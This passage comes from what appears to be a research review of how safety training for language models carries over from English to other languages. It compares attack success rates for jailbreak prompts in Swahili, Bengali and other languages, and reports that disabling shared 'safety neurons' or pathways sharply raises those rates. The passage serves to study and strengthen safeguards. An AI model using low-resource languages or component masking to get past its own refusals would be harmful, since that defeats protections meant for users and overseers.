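The constant β balances the two gaps. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English value, and a second term in the full loss keeps the English hidden states near where they started. While the other language's gap is too small, training makes its safe answers more likely and its unsafe ones less likely. The translated text determines the direction of this update, and the English value determines how far it goes.

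A poor anchor can therefore leave a model less safe. When *MPO* replaced the English gap with the Bengali one, the average attack success rate on MultiJail rose from 31.9% to 58.2%, and the rate in English itself rose from 14.6% to 35.6%. The method also assumes that per-token averages are comparable across languages. If a tokenizer breaks Bengali words into many pieces, the later pieces of each word are easy to predict in both safe and unsafe answers. That probably shrinks the measured gap even if the model's preference for the safe answer is just as strong.

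The multilingual consistency loss of Bu and colleagues works on hidden states instead. They take a prompt and its translations, pass the final-layer state of each one's last token through a linear map, and scale the results to length 1. The resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix, whose singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, show how strongly the vectors extend along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie on one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The loss rewards a large σ₁ relative to the rest:

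consistency loss = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ sets how sharply the loss favors the largest value. With two languages and a positive cosine *c* between the vectors, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). A cosine of 0.2 gives 1.10 and 0.89, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 1.38 and 0.32. If τ is 1, the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.30 as the cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

This formula treats all languages alike. English becomes the anchor because Bu and colleagues add the consistency loss to ordinary safety training in English, while the other languages contribute only translated prompts without answers. The consistency loss is meant to create the overlap, and the English examples supply the refusals. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of safe answers in Swahili reached 92.8%, compared with 7.2% after English DPO alone. All ten languages had translated prompts in the training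 data, and the lowest share among them was 91.1%, in Pashto. The hidden states also became uniformly similar across languages.

Uniform similarity has the same weakness as the linear model. Its consistency loss is lowest when translations of the same prompt point in the same direction, but it does not keep different prompts apart. A model that gave every prompt the same direction would also minimize the loss. Only training on the English safety data counteracts this. Bu and colleagues filtered those data to prompts with both a safe answer to prefer and an unsafe one to reject, so they probably include few plainly harmless requests.

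Multiple-choice exams in many languages show that neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.7%, and Gemma-2-9B-it's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. But these exams are a poor test of whether a model now refuses harmless questions, such as a Swahili speaker asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

Bu and colleagues also applied the loss at different depths and found that later layers gave more safety and consistency. Exam accuracy across languages improved when they used middle-to-late layers but dropped when they used the last one. This fits the pattern in which the middle layers mainly represent meaning and the final layers represent the specific language again. The final layer's state determines the next word, so pulling a Swahili prompt toward English there may lead the model to answer in English. The main test may not penalize this, because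 the judge's instructions do not mention the language of the answer.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* has the model teach itself. A student copy receives a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali. A teacher copy of the same model receives the Bengali prompt, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student learns to give each next token the probability that the teacher gives it:

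loss = average over tokens of weight × KL[*p*(token | Bengali prompt) ‖ *p*(token | Bengali prompt, English prompt, instruction)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both distributions depend on the answer so far, which either the student or the teacher can write. The weight is high where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Before normalization, it equals the teacher's confidence multiplied by the probability the student gives to tokens other than the teacher's preferred one. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the preferred token a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the student gives it 95%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. This concentrates training on the words that decide whether an answer becomes a refusal.

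The teacher can read the English prompt, so it needs to write usable Bengali but doesn't need Bengali and English to share representations. The student has to reach the same answer from the Bengali prompt alone. It could learn to connect that prompt to what the model already does in English, or it could learn to refuse in Bengali separately. The loss depends only on the output, so it is the same for both if they produce the same answer. Because the training prompts are all harmful, the loss also doesn't penalize a student that refuses everything in Bengali.

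Of the three objectives, only the consistency loss is designed to create overlap between languages. *MPO* and self-distillation can improve a language they train on without that overlap, but they rely on it to improve a language absent from their training data. Output training can still bring languages closer as a side effect. Bu and colleagues found that *MPO* raised the overall similarity between languages, though most remained weakly related.

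### Finding the shared parts of a model

The linear model assumes that the same weights control refusal in English and the other language. Two studies looked for such weights in real models. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention weights, which move information between tokens. They treated single rows or columns of the weight matrices as neurons and measured how much the model's output changed when they switched each one off. For each language, they took the 3% of neurons in each layer that mattered most for 802 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests, some worded to get past a model's safeguards). They then removed those also in the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary tasks. The two lists overlapped by more than 90%, which left under 0.3% of neurons as safety neurons. A language's shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons for English.

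*Who Bridges Safety?* used a similar subtraction on the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process tokens one at a time. It then linked two safety neurons in neighboring layers if they tended to be active together more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. It also linked them if setting the earlier neuron to its usual value for harmless prompts changed the later one clearly more than doing the same to a random neuron did. These links form a language's safety pathway, and the part that overlaps with English's pathway is called the shared pathway.

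To test whether these components matter, both studies masked them, meaning they disabled a neuron or fixed it at its average value for harmless prompts. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over non-English languages, on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful instructions.

| Attack success rate, in % | Before masking | Random components masked | Shared components masked |
|---|---|---|---|
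| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 18.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Pathways, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |

Refusals in other languages therefore depend partly on components that English also uses. Masking all of a language's safety neurons raised Llama's attack success rate by 36.8 points, averaged over a set of languages that included English, while masking the shared ones raised it by only 6.4 points in the other languages. Most of the effect seems to lie outside the shared set, so these results don't support the stronger claim by Zhang and colleagues that these languages rely strictly on the English-aligned neurons.

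The pathway results are stronger, but one is odd. In Qwen, masking the shared pathway raised the rate to 91.7%, while masking the whole pathway that contains it raised the rate only to 82.7%. If each component added some safety independently, masking the whole pathway would do at least as much damage as masking part of it. The components must therefore interact, which a count of them doesn't capture. Both studies report that models refuse more often in languages with more shared components, but those languages also tend to have more pretraining text, so the correlation can't show whether the shared components or the extra text is responsible.

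### Why overlap alone is not enough

*Who Bridges Safety?* also derives a more general version of the linear result. Let *L*(en) and *L*(other) be the training losses on safety examples in the two languages. The gradient of a loss, written *g* here, shows how it changes as each parameter changes. The method trains on both languages, with a weight α on the other one, but updates only parameters in the English safety pathway. For a small step of size η, the loss in the other language changes by approximately

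change in *L*(other) ≈ −η × [*g*(en) · *g*(other) + α × *g*(other) · *g*(other)]

where both gradients cover only the shared pathway. A negative change is an improvement. The first term is the transfer from English and plays the same role as *r*(en) · *r*(other) in the linear model. The second is direct training on the other language. If both gradients have length 1, their cosine is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.2 + 0.5. Direct training then provides more than two thirds of the improvement. With a cosine of 0.9, English provides nearly two thirds.

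A shared pathway doesn't guarantee transfer, because safety training in English and in another language can require changing the same parameters in different directions. If the two gradients are at right angles, English training doesn't help the other language, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the model less safe in that language.

As a check, *Who Bridges Safety?* compared how neurons in the shared pathway respond to harm in English and in nine other languages. The cosine similarities between the English responses and the others were positive in all three models tested, and clearly higher than in random pathways of the same size. They were generally higher for languages with more pretraining text, and the paper gives Nepali as an example of a language that may depend more on direct training. These results support the formula only indirectly, because they measure neuron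 activity and the formula is about gradients.

The derivation also assumes that a language's safety gradient is close to zero outside its own pathway, which doesn't seem to hold for Llama. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, training the chosen pathways cut Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%. Training a random set of pathways of the same size cut it to 9.0%, which is about 85% of that improvement. Random pathways helped much less in Gemma-2 and Qwen3, so the assumption may be reasonable for those models.

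### Leaving one language out

Both studies then trained only the English safety components on translated safety data and tested the model in a language left out of that data. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, and *Who Bridges Safety?* used Gemma-2-9B.

| MultiJail attack success rate, in % | Llama, before | Llama, held out | Gemma, before | Gemma, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 72.9 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 7.3 |
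| Nepali | 55.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| Korean | 30.4 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Afrikaans | 27.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Thai | 19.4 | 7.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Hungarian | not tested | not tested | 9.2 | 4.4 |

The starting figures are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give 65.7% for Bengali in another comparison, apparently because they swapped the Bengali and Korean baselines between their two tests. *MPO* reports 49.5% for the same model on the same prompts. The reductions are large whichever figure is used. The failure rate in Nepali fell by about three quarters in both models, which is surprising if Nepali depends heavily on direct training.

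One reason may be that each model received safety data in all the remaining languages as well as English, so the experiments don't measure transfer from English alone. Some transfer could come from a related language, as between Bengali and Nepali. The held-out languages don't include Swahili or Amharic, so the results provide little evidence about the languages least represented in pretraining.

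Neither study fully excludes over-refusal as another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues show examples of harmless requests that their trained model still answers, but they give no refusal rates. *Who Bridges Safety?* measured refusals on XSTest, an English test with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The rate fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. On exam questions in several languages, all three models refused less than 1% of the time. They are therefore unlikely to refuse requests indiscriminately, but this doesn't show how they treat harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Bengali or Nepali.

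Training the same components on English data alone is a better test of transfer from English, but the results are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered Llama's average attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 7.2% but raised Gemma's from 7.8% to 42.9%. Yet *Who Bridges Safety?* found that English-only training lowered Gemma's rate on the same test from 3.8% to 1.2%. The two studies trained different parts of the model and averaged over different languages, which may explain the disagreement, but neither tested this.

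In Qwen3-8B, masking the shared pathway raised the attack success rate on MultiJail by 35 points, so the model was using common components to refuse in other languages. Yet training the English pathway on English data alone did not lower the average attack success rate, which was 23.4% afterward. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that the rate fell to 8.3% when translated safety data was added and the same parameters were trained.

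## What happens in languages left out of safety training

The leave-one-out experiments held out one language at a time and never held out Swahili. Yang and colleagues ran a harder test with seven held-out languages, including Swahili. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on English, Chinese and Korean prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They used GPT-4o to write refusals to the prompts and to translate the English data into Chinese and Korean. They then tested the models on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

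"Held out" here means left out of the safety data. Both models' pretraining data still included some Swahili web text. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 34.9% on a Swahili multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%. These tests therefore show whether safety training carries over to a language that was in the pretraining data but not the safety data, and can't show what happens in a language that was in neither.

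### How much ordinary training transfers

The simplest method is plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the safe answers. On MultiJail, it lowered Llama's attack success rate from 17% to 2% in Thai, from 39% to 16% in Bengali and from 46% to 38% in Swahili. Relative to the starting rates, which differ widely, these are reductions of 88%, 59% and 17%.

The table gives this share for the average of the two tests. Almost all the published rates are whole percentages, which suggests that each test used about 100 prompts per language. Averaging the tests slightly reduces the noise from such small samples. Yang and colleagues designed the LASA method to use shared representations.

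| Held-out language | Llama, failures before (%) | Removed by fine-tuning (%) | Removed by LASA (%) | Qwen, failures before (%) | Removed by fine-tuning (%) | Removed by LASA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 22.0 | 86 | 100 | 10.0 | 90 | 75 |
| Arabic | 16.0 | 72 | 91 | 11.5 | 96 | 83 |
| Italian | 13.5 | 93 | 100 | 7.5 | 87 | 87 |
| Vietnamese | 12.0 | 79 | 92 | 7.5 | 87 | 80 |
| Javanese | 10.5 | 67 | 86 | 17.0 | 50 | 82 |
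| Bengali | 52.0 | 57 | 79 | 39.5 | 63 | 73 |
| Swahili | 52.0 | 20 | 77 | 71.0 | 17 | 73 |

Llama starts out equally unsafe in Bengali and Swahili, but fine-tuning removes nearly three times as large a share of the failures in Bengali as in Swahili, so the starting rate can't explain why Swahili gains so little. The necessity claim could explain this if Swahili shares less with the training languages than Bengali does, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure that for each language.

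Pretraining can't be the whole explanation either, because the result also depends on the training method. Yang and colleagues tried KTO, which learns from answers labeled individually as good or bad. It lowered Llama's Swahili failure rate on MultiJail to 19%, removing 59% of the failures, while plain fine-tuning removed only 17% of them. Both methods started from the same model, and therefore the same Swahili hidden states, and used the same three languages. The paper gives Llama's Swahili rate under another method, DPO, as 19% in one place and 29% in another, so differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence.

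Qwen improved less than Llama. Its Swahili rate on MultiJail was 56% before training and 44% to 57% afterward, depending on which of the six ordinary methods was used. KTO, which worked best for Llama, raised Qwen's rate by one point.

### A classifier at the semantic bottleneck

LASA has three steps. Yang and colleagues first locate the semantic bottleneck, the layer where hidden states group most clearly by meaning instead of language. They then freeze the model and train a small neural network, well under 1% of the model's size, to label each prompt as harmful or harmless from its hidden state at that layer. The network outputs a number *z*, which the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns into a probability of harm. Its loss is

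loss = −log σ(*z*) for a harmful prompt, and −log(1 − σ(*z*)) for a harmless one

The classifier is trained only on English, Chinese and Korean examples. If it gives a harmful prompt a score *z* of 2, its estimated probability of harm is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If *z* is −2, the loss is 2.13.

The last step uses a version of KTO to train the main model to follow the classifier's verdict. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system precedes the answer with a sentence saying that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

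On MultiJail, LASA lowered the Swahili rate to 8% in Llama and 13% in Qwen. In one published example, a user asks in Swahili for an article claiming that the September 11 attacks were a hoax. The model trained with DPO starts to write the article, while the one trained with LASA refuses.

LASA's benefit is concentrated in Swahili. Across the other nine languages, ORPO, one of the ordinary methods, does slightly better than LASA on HarmBench. Its average failure rate is 2.2% in Llama and 2.1% in Qwen, compared with 2.6% and 3.4% for LASA. For most of these languages, ordinary training had already solved most of the problem that LASA addresses.

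The Swahili result is good evidence that, before this training, Llama and Qwen already had a representation of harm that was partly shared across languages, at least for the kinds of prompt in these tests. The classifier was trained on hidden states from the frozen model, with no Swahili examples. To detect harm in Swahili, it had to use something in those states that separates harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili as well as in the three training languages.

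Plain fine-tuning used the same three languages and still left about four fifths of the Swahili failures. That counts against the claim that a shared representation is enough for safety training to transfer, because the representation was there and the training didn't use it. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can change any layer, and nothing in its loss favors features that also work in Swahili. If a late-layer feature specific to English, Chinese and Korean text separates the training prompts well enough, the loss falls as far as it would with a shared feature. LASA, by contrast, has to base the decision on a layer where Swahili is closer to the other languages.

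The evidence better supports the claim that transfer requires a usable shared representation. LASA succeeds where one exists, as expected, and Yang and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy in a language rises with the model's general ability in it.

### Moving the classifier to other layers

To check this explanation, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier at two layers near Llama's input and two near its output. The average attack success rate across ten languages and both tests rose as the classifier moved away from the bottleneck in either direction.

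| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 |
| KTO without a classifier | 4.4 |
| LASA, classifier at the final layer | 8.0 |
| LASA, classifier at the bottleneck | 2.8 |

A classifier at the final layer is worse than no classifier. The model probably learns to rely on the added warning, so when the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the missing warning makes the model more likely to answer. The experiment supports detecting harmful prompts from the middle layers, but five layers in one model are too few to show that silhouette scores identify the best layer. The averages also don't show how much of the difference comes from Swahili, the language for which the choice of layer should matter most.

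The added sentence makes LASA an indirect test of transfer. The later layers only have to follow an explicit instruction, which a chat model can already do, whereas in ordinary training they have to turn a Swahili hidden state into a refusal. LASA therefore resembles a content filter attached to a chatbot, and its success is better evidence that the model can recognize harm in Swahili than that English refusals carry over on their own.

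The classifier probably distinguishes harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones rather than flagging nearly all of them, which would also produce a low attack success rate. In plots of Llama's middle layers, harmful prompts in English and Swahili form one cluster and harmless prompts in both languages form another. Accuracy on a multilingual exam also rose, from 48.5% to 50.0% in Llama and by nearly ten points in Qwen, so the models weren't refusing everything. Refusal rates for harmless Swahili requests on sensitive subjects would be better evidence than either of these results.

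How the main model learns to use the verdict also matters more in Swahili than elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues replaced KTO with plain fine-tuning or ORPO in the last step, the overall average changed by about one point, but in Swahili, Llama's average rate over the two tests ranged from 12% to 19% and Qwen's from 15.5% to 28.5%. Changing the translation tool used to prepare the data made less difference, with Llama's Swahili rate on MultiJail ranging from 5% to 9%.

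Emoji served as an unusual held-out language. When the symbols replaced the words of a harmful request almost one for one, LASA cut the failure rate from 29% to 3%. When the model had to infer the request from loosely connected symbols, LASA cut the rate from 33% to 11%, while ORPO without a classifier reached 4%. A hidden state in the middle of the network can only contain a meaning that the model has worked out by that point. The same limit should apply to Swahili requests whose harm is only implied, but the main tests consist mostly of explicit requests.

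### Self-distillation in two models

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, one copy of the model (the teacher) is given the English prompt and teaches another copy (the student) that isn't. Safety in Swahili, which was held out of training, improved greatly in one model and much less in another. The training prompts, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, came from XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts with professionally checked translations. Either the teacher or the student can write the practice answers. The table gives MultiJail results for the six held-out languages with teacher-written answers.

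| Held-out language | Llama-3-8B, before (%) | After (%) | Share removed (%) | Qwen3-8B, before (%) | After (%) | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5 | 2.9 | 87 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 89 |
| Vietnamese | 13.7 | 1.3 | 91 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 79 |
| Korean | 17.5 | 1.9 | 89 | 13.3 | 2.9 | 79 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 2.2 | 79 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 70 |
| Javanese | 39.4 | 11.1 | 72 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 11 |
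| Swahili | 69.5 | 6.0 | 91 | 94.9 | 63.8 | 33 |

With student-written answers, the Swahili rate fell further in Llama, to 4.1%, but only to 67.6% in Qwen3.

Llama-3-8B is the best candidate so far for a counterexample to the necessity claim. Its failures fell by at least as large a share in Swahili as in Italian, although Swahili has far less text on the web. It would be a counterexample if Swahili shared little with English in this model. Oppong and colleagues found a retained component of 27.3% for Swahili in Llama, which is low but well above zero, and nobody has shown that this figure holds for Llama-3-8B. LASA's results for the slightly newer Llama-3.1 also suggest that Swahili shares something useful with other languages in that model.

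In the linear model of transfer, a modest overlap with English can also be enough for a language to benefit from English safety training. If the refusal score rises a quarter as much in Swahili as in English, heavy training can still push most harmful Swahili prompts past the refusal threshold. Raising the scores of those prompts further doesn't lower the failure rate. Training can therefore remove the same share of failures in two languages whose overlap with English is very different.

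The Swahili result is unlikely to be due to Llama refusing requests indiscriminately. After training with student-written answers, Llama still solved 29.2% of a set of school mathematics problems in Swahili, down from 30.4%, and its Swahili exam score barely changed.

The English prompt seems to matter for this success. When the teacher received a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the instruction to reason in English, Llama's average failure rate over the ten languages rose from 2.0% to 11.6%, and its average exam accuracy fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. Chinese can replace English in this role with similar results, at least in Qwen3. With teacher-written answers, the average failure rate was 10.7% with a Chinese prompt and instruction, compared with 9.9% with English ones.

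Ordinary methods trained on the same four languages did much worse in Swahili. Plain fine-tuning left the rate at 50.8% in Llama-3-8B and 96.2% in Qwen3-8B, and ORPO raised it from 69.5% to 77.5% in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-7B, an older model, plain fine-tuning lowered the English rate from 1.0% to zero but raised the Swahili rate from 32.1% to 94.9% and the Thai rate from 51.4% to 95.9%. Safety training can therefore damage a model's performance in languages it leaves out. But these rates also count unusable answers, and the model's average exam accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.0%. It may have lost the ability to write Swahili and Thai rather than become more willing to help with harmful requests.

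### Unsafe answers and unusable ones

The same question arises for Qwen3, because *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* counts an answer as a failure if the judge labels it unsafe or invalid. After training, 63.8% of all Swahili answers still fail, with 57.1% invalid and only 6.7% unsafe. MultiJail has 315 prompts, so 180 answers were incoherent or off topic, 21 were harmful and 114 were safe and usable. The last column of the table leaves out the invalid responses and gives the unsafe share of the rest.

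| Swahili answers after self-distillation | Invalid (%) | Unsafe (%) | Safe and usable (%) | Unsafe share of valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher-written | 39.7 | 13.7 | 46.7 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, student-written | 27.6 | 5.7 | 66.7 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, teacher-written | 57.1 | 6.7 | 36.2 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, student-written | 61.0 | 6.7 | 32.4 | 17 |

Qwen3 gives Swahili speakers an unacceptable answer in 63.8% of cases, but this headline figure includes nonsense. It gives an attacker harmful help in 6.7% of cases, so the headline figure makes the danger look about ten times as large. The 6.7% figure alone, however, would make a model that mostly writes nonsense look safe. Among the answers that make sense, 16% are unsafe, well above the total failure rate of 1.6% in Italian.

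The paper doesn't split the model's failures before safety training into harmful answers and nonsense, which limits what can be concluded from the drop in failures from 94.9% to 63.8%. If most of the original failures were harmful answers, training replaced many of them with nonsense. If most were already nonsense, training taught the model to write usable refusals to about a third of the prompts. The second possibility looks more likely, since the one Swahili answer the paper prints from before safety training repeats the same few words.

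That example may also show what safety training changed. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning in English before it answers. Before safety training, the model misreads a Swahili question about selling a family member for sex as one about a wedding. After training, it interprets the question correctly and starts to check whether the request is illegal or harmful, but then gives an incoherent Swahili answer. The paper concludes that the trained model recognizes the harm but can't express the refusal, though one example can't show how often this happens.

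If it's common, Qwen3's high failure rate is poor evidence for the necessity claim. That claim predicts that transfer fails because the model doesn't connect the Swahili prompt to its English counterpart, but Qwen3 may have made the connection and then failed to write a usable response. It would be a different problem for the sufficiency claim, because a model may represent a Swahili prompt well and still be unable to give a usable refusal in Swahili.

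Multiple-choice exams test reading, so a model's score doesn't show whether it can write in the language. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 42.7% on the Swahili exam and Llama-3-8B scored 36.4%, yet Qwen3-8B is the one that fails to write coherent Swahili.

Invalid answers also complicate LASA's results. Yang and colleagues defend their attack success rates partly by pointing out that both of their models score reasonably well on exams in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Their judge had no category for invalid answers, though its definitions of "safe" and "unsafe" closely match those in the self-distillation study. LASA's 13% in Swahili for Qwen2.5-7B therefore isn't comparable to the 33.3% or 53.3% that self-distillation leaves in the same model, because those figures include invalid answers. It is more comparable to the rate of unsafe answers alone, which is 5.7% or 13.7%. By that measure,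 the two methods perform roughly equally, although they used different training languages. It is unknown how many of LASA's safe Swahili answers were usable.

Differences in how studies count failures can be larger than the effects of safety training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any safety training by the researchers, Bu and colleagues report a Swahili failure rate on MultiJail of 30.8%, Yang and colleagues report 56%, and the self-distillation study reports 99.1%. The 99.1% figure includes invalid responses, which probably explains most of the gap, though the studies may also differ in how they sampled prompts and generated answers.

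Bu and colleagues trained a version of the same model with *MPO*. In Swahili, attacks on it succeeded for only 0.3% of MultiJail prompts, but only 4.4% of its answers passed as safe on their PKU-SafeRLHF test, which has a stricter judge. A model that had learned to produce harmless nonsense in Swahili would get this pair of scores, so a near-zero attack success rate is weak evidence of refusal unless someone has checked that the answers make sense.

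The judges are probably not the main problem. GPT-5.5 and another model, GLM-5.2, regraded the self-distillation answers, and both sets of grades showed a sharp fall in average failures, although they ranked some methods differently. The invalid label is the least certain. Five people checked a sample of answers, and their agreement with one another was 96.5% for safe answers but 90.2% for invalid ones. They read English machine translations, which can make broken Swahili look more coherent than it is.

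### Training on English alone, with and without translated prompts

Yang and colleagues' experiment and the self-distillation study both used several training languages, so some of the improvement in Swahili could come from Korean or Arabic instead of English. Bu and colleagues' DPO experiment avoids this problem because it trained only on English, and they also used MultiJail for testing. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training removed 61% of the failures in English, 63% in Italian, 46% in Bengali and 19% in Swahili. Swahili again improved far less than Bengali, although their starting failure rates were similar, at about 31% for Swahili and 33% for Bengali. Plain fine-tuning produced the same pattern in Llama with a different set of training languages.

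The pattern is less clear in Gemma-2-9B-it, which was already much safer. English DPO reduced its failures by 41% in Swahili (from 22 to 13) but by only 14% in Javanese (from 21 to 18). These percentages are based on very few prompts.

Bu and colleagues also tested their consistency loss, which makes the hidden states of translated prompts more similar, in Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. The training data had no translations in these languages.

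| Average failure rate in the five held-out languages (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| English DPO | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| *MPO* | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| English DPO with consistency loss | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Qwen's failures on 1,575 prompts fell from 127 to 57 with English DPO and to 8 with the consistency loss. *MPO* also trains on safe and unsafe answers in languages other than English, but it did no better than English DPO alone in the held-out languages. Bringing hidden states closer together across languages seems to help even languages left out of that training, perhaps because the same weights process them.

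Holding out Thai, Vietnamese, Korean, Italian and Javanese is a much easier test than holding out Swahili, because Qwen already handled at least 90% of the prompts safely in the first four and just under 90% in Javanese. Swahili, Pashto and Kurdish, where its problems were worst, all had translated prompts in the training data. The strongest test of the necessity claim would be a language with a poor initial connection to English and no translated prompts, and the experiment doesn't include one. The result does suggest that training on English data alone misses some safety gains even in well-represented languages, which is weak evidence against the sufficiency claim.

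As in the ten languages with translated prompts, over-refusal may account for part of the improvement, because MultiJail contains no harmless prompts.

### When English training fails in Italian

Safety training in English does not transfer reliably even to Italian, which has plenty of text online, uses the same script as English and benefited from most of the methods above. This suggests that shared representations are not sufficient for transfer. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) fine-tuned small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, either on English safety data alone or on English and Italian data together. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. The safety improvements from English-only fine-tuning sometimes failed to carry over to Italian, and this fine-tuning made some models worse.

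Wu and Brandao's finding doesn't fit well with the results of Yang and colleagues, who removed every Italian failure on MultiJail in both of their models by plain fine-tuning in English, Chinese and Korean. Wu and Brandao used smaller models, and fine-tuning on three languages may discourage a model from relying on features specific to English. Nobody has tested whether either difference explains the disagreement.

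Adding Italian data didn't solve the problem. Wu and Brandao report that bilingual fine-tuning repeatedly did worse than other methods, so part of the difficulty may be with fine-tuning small models in any language. This weakens their result as evidence against the idea that closely matched hidden states are enough for safety training to transfer. A clear counterexample would be a model that has closely matched English and Italian hidden states and improves in English after English training, but doesn't improve in Italian.

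Changing the instructions in the prompt generally worked without altering any weights, so some of these models could apparently already give safer answers. Fine-tuning failed to make them do so reliably, and more Italian text in pretraining would not obviously fix that.

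## Whether representations, script or pretraining data predict transfer

English safety training removes most failures in Thai but few in Swahili, and in some models it doesn't even help in Italian. If shared representations explain these differences, languages that the model aligns more closely with English should gain more. This closeness to English should also predict the gain better than simpler factors such as the language's script or the amount of text online.

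### Sentence retrieval and the fall in toxicity

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, compared alignment with transfer on a related task, keeping a model from writing toxic text. They used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a harmless continuation to prefer and a toxic one to avoid. The models then continued about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored them.

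| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation, before (%) | After English training (%) | Correlation between retrieval accuracy and fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 | 0.73 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 | 0.59 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 | not given |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 | not given |

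Li and colleagues measured alignment by checking how often they could retrieve the right English sentence from a translation's hidden state, using 200 of the toxic prompts in every language. They averaged this retrieval accuracy over all layers. They measured transfer as the percentage drop, in each language, in the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations. The correlations mean that retrieval accuracy accounts for 35% to 61% of the variation in this drop between languages, depending on the model.

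This is a cleaner test of transfer from English than most of the refusal experiments. The training data was all English, so training in other languages can't explain the improvement. mGPT and BLOOM had also only been pretrained, whereas released chat models have usually had undisclosed safety training.

The correlations are rough estimates because they are based on only 16 or 17 languages. A true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9 could plausibly produce the 0.73 in mGPT. Much of that correlation may also come from a gap between two groups of languages. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French have both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. This gap would produce a high correlation even if alignment did not predict the fall in toxicity within either group. These seven languages also share an alphabet and many related words with English,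 so alignment is only one of several possible reasons why toxicity fell more in them.

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four tested languages with the fewest pretraining tokens. The first three use non-Latin scripts, but Czech uses the Latin alphabet. Its poor result is weak evidence, from a single language, that the amount of pretraining text matters more than script.

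Retrieval accuracy probably reflects surface similarity as well as shared meaning, because the average includes the early layers, where a model can match a Spanish sentence to its English translation through names and similar spellings. All 200 prompts were also toxic, so the score measures whether a model can tell one toxic sentence from another across languages, whereas transfer in the linear model depends on the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The study included no low-resource languages because Perspective API doesn't support them, so we can't use the correlation to predict transfer to Swahili or Amharic.

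The differences between models in the table give little evidence about pretraining, because the safety training also differed. Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM, but under 2% of the parameters in the larger models. When they trained the smaller BLOOM with the partial method, it stayed more toxic than when they trained all its parameters. Llama 3 and Aya-23 are comparable because both had the partial training. English dominates Llama 3's pretraining, while Aya-23's developers built it for many languages. Yet the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by 69% in Llama 3 and 59% in Aya-23, so safety training doesn't necessarily transfer better in a more multilingual model.

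### Neurons that respond in many languages

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause of the transfer inside mGPT. They examined its feed-forward layers, each of which adds up the contributions of many neurons:

layer output = Σ activation(*k*ⱼ · *h*) × *v*ⱼ

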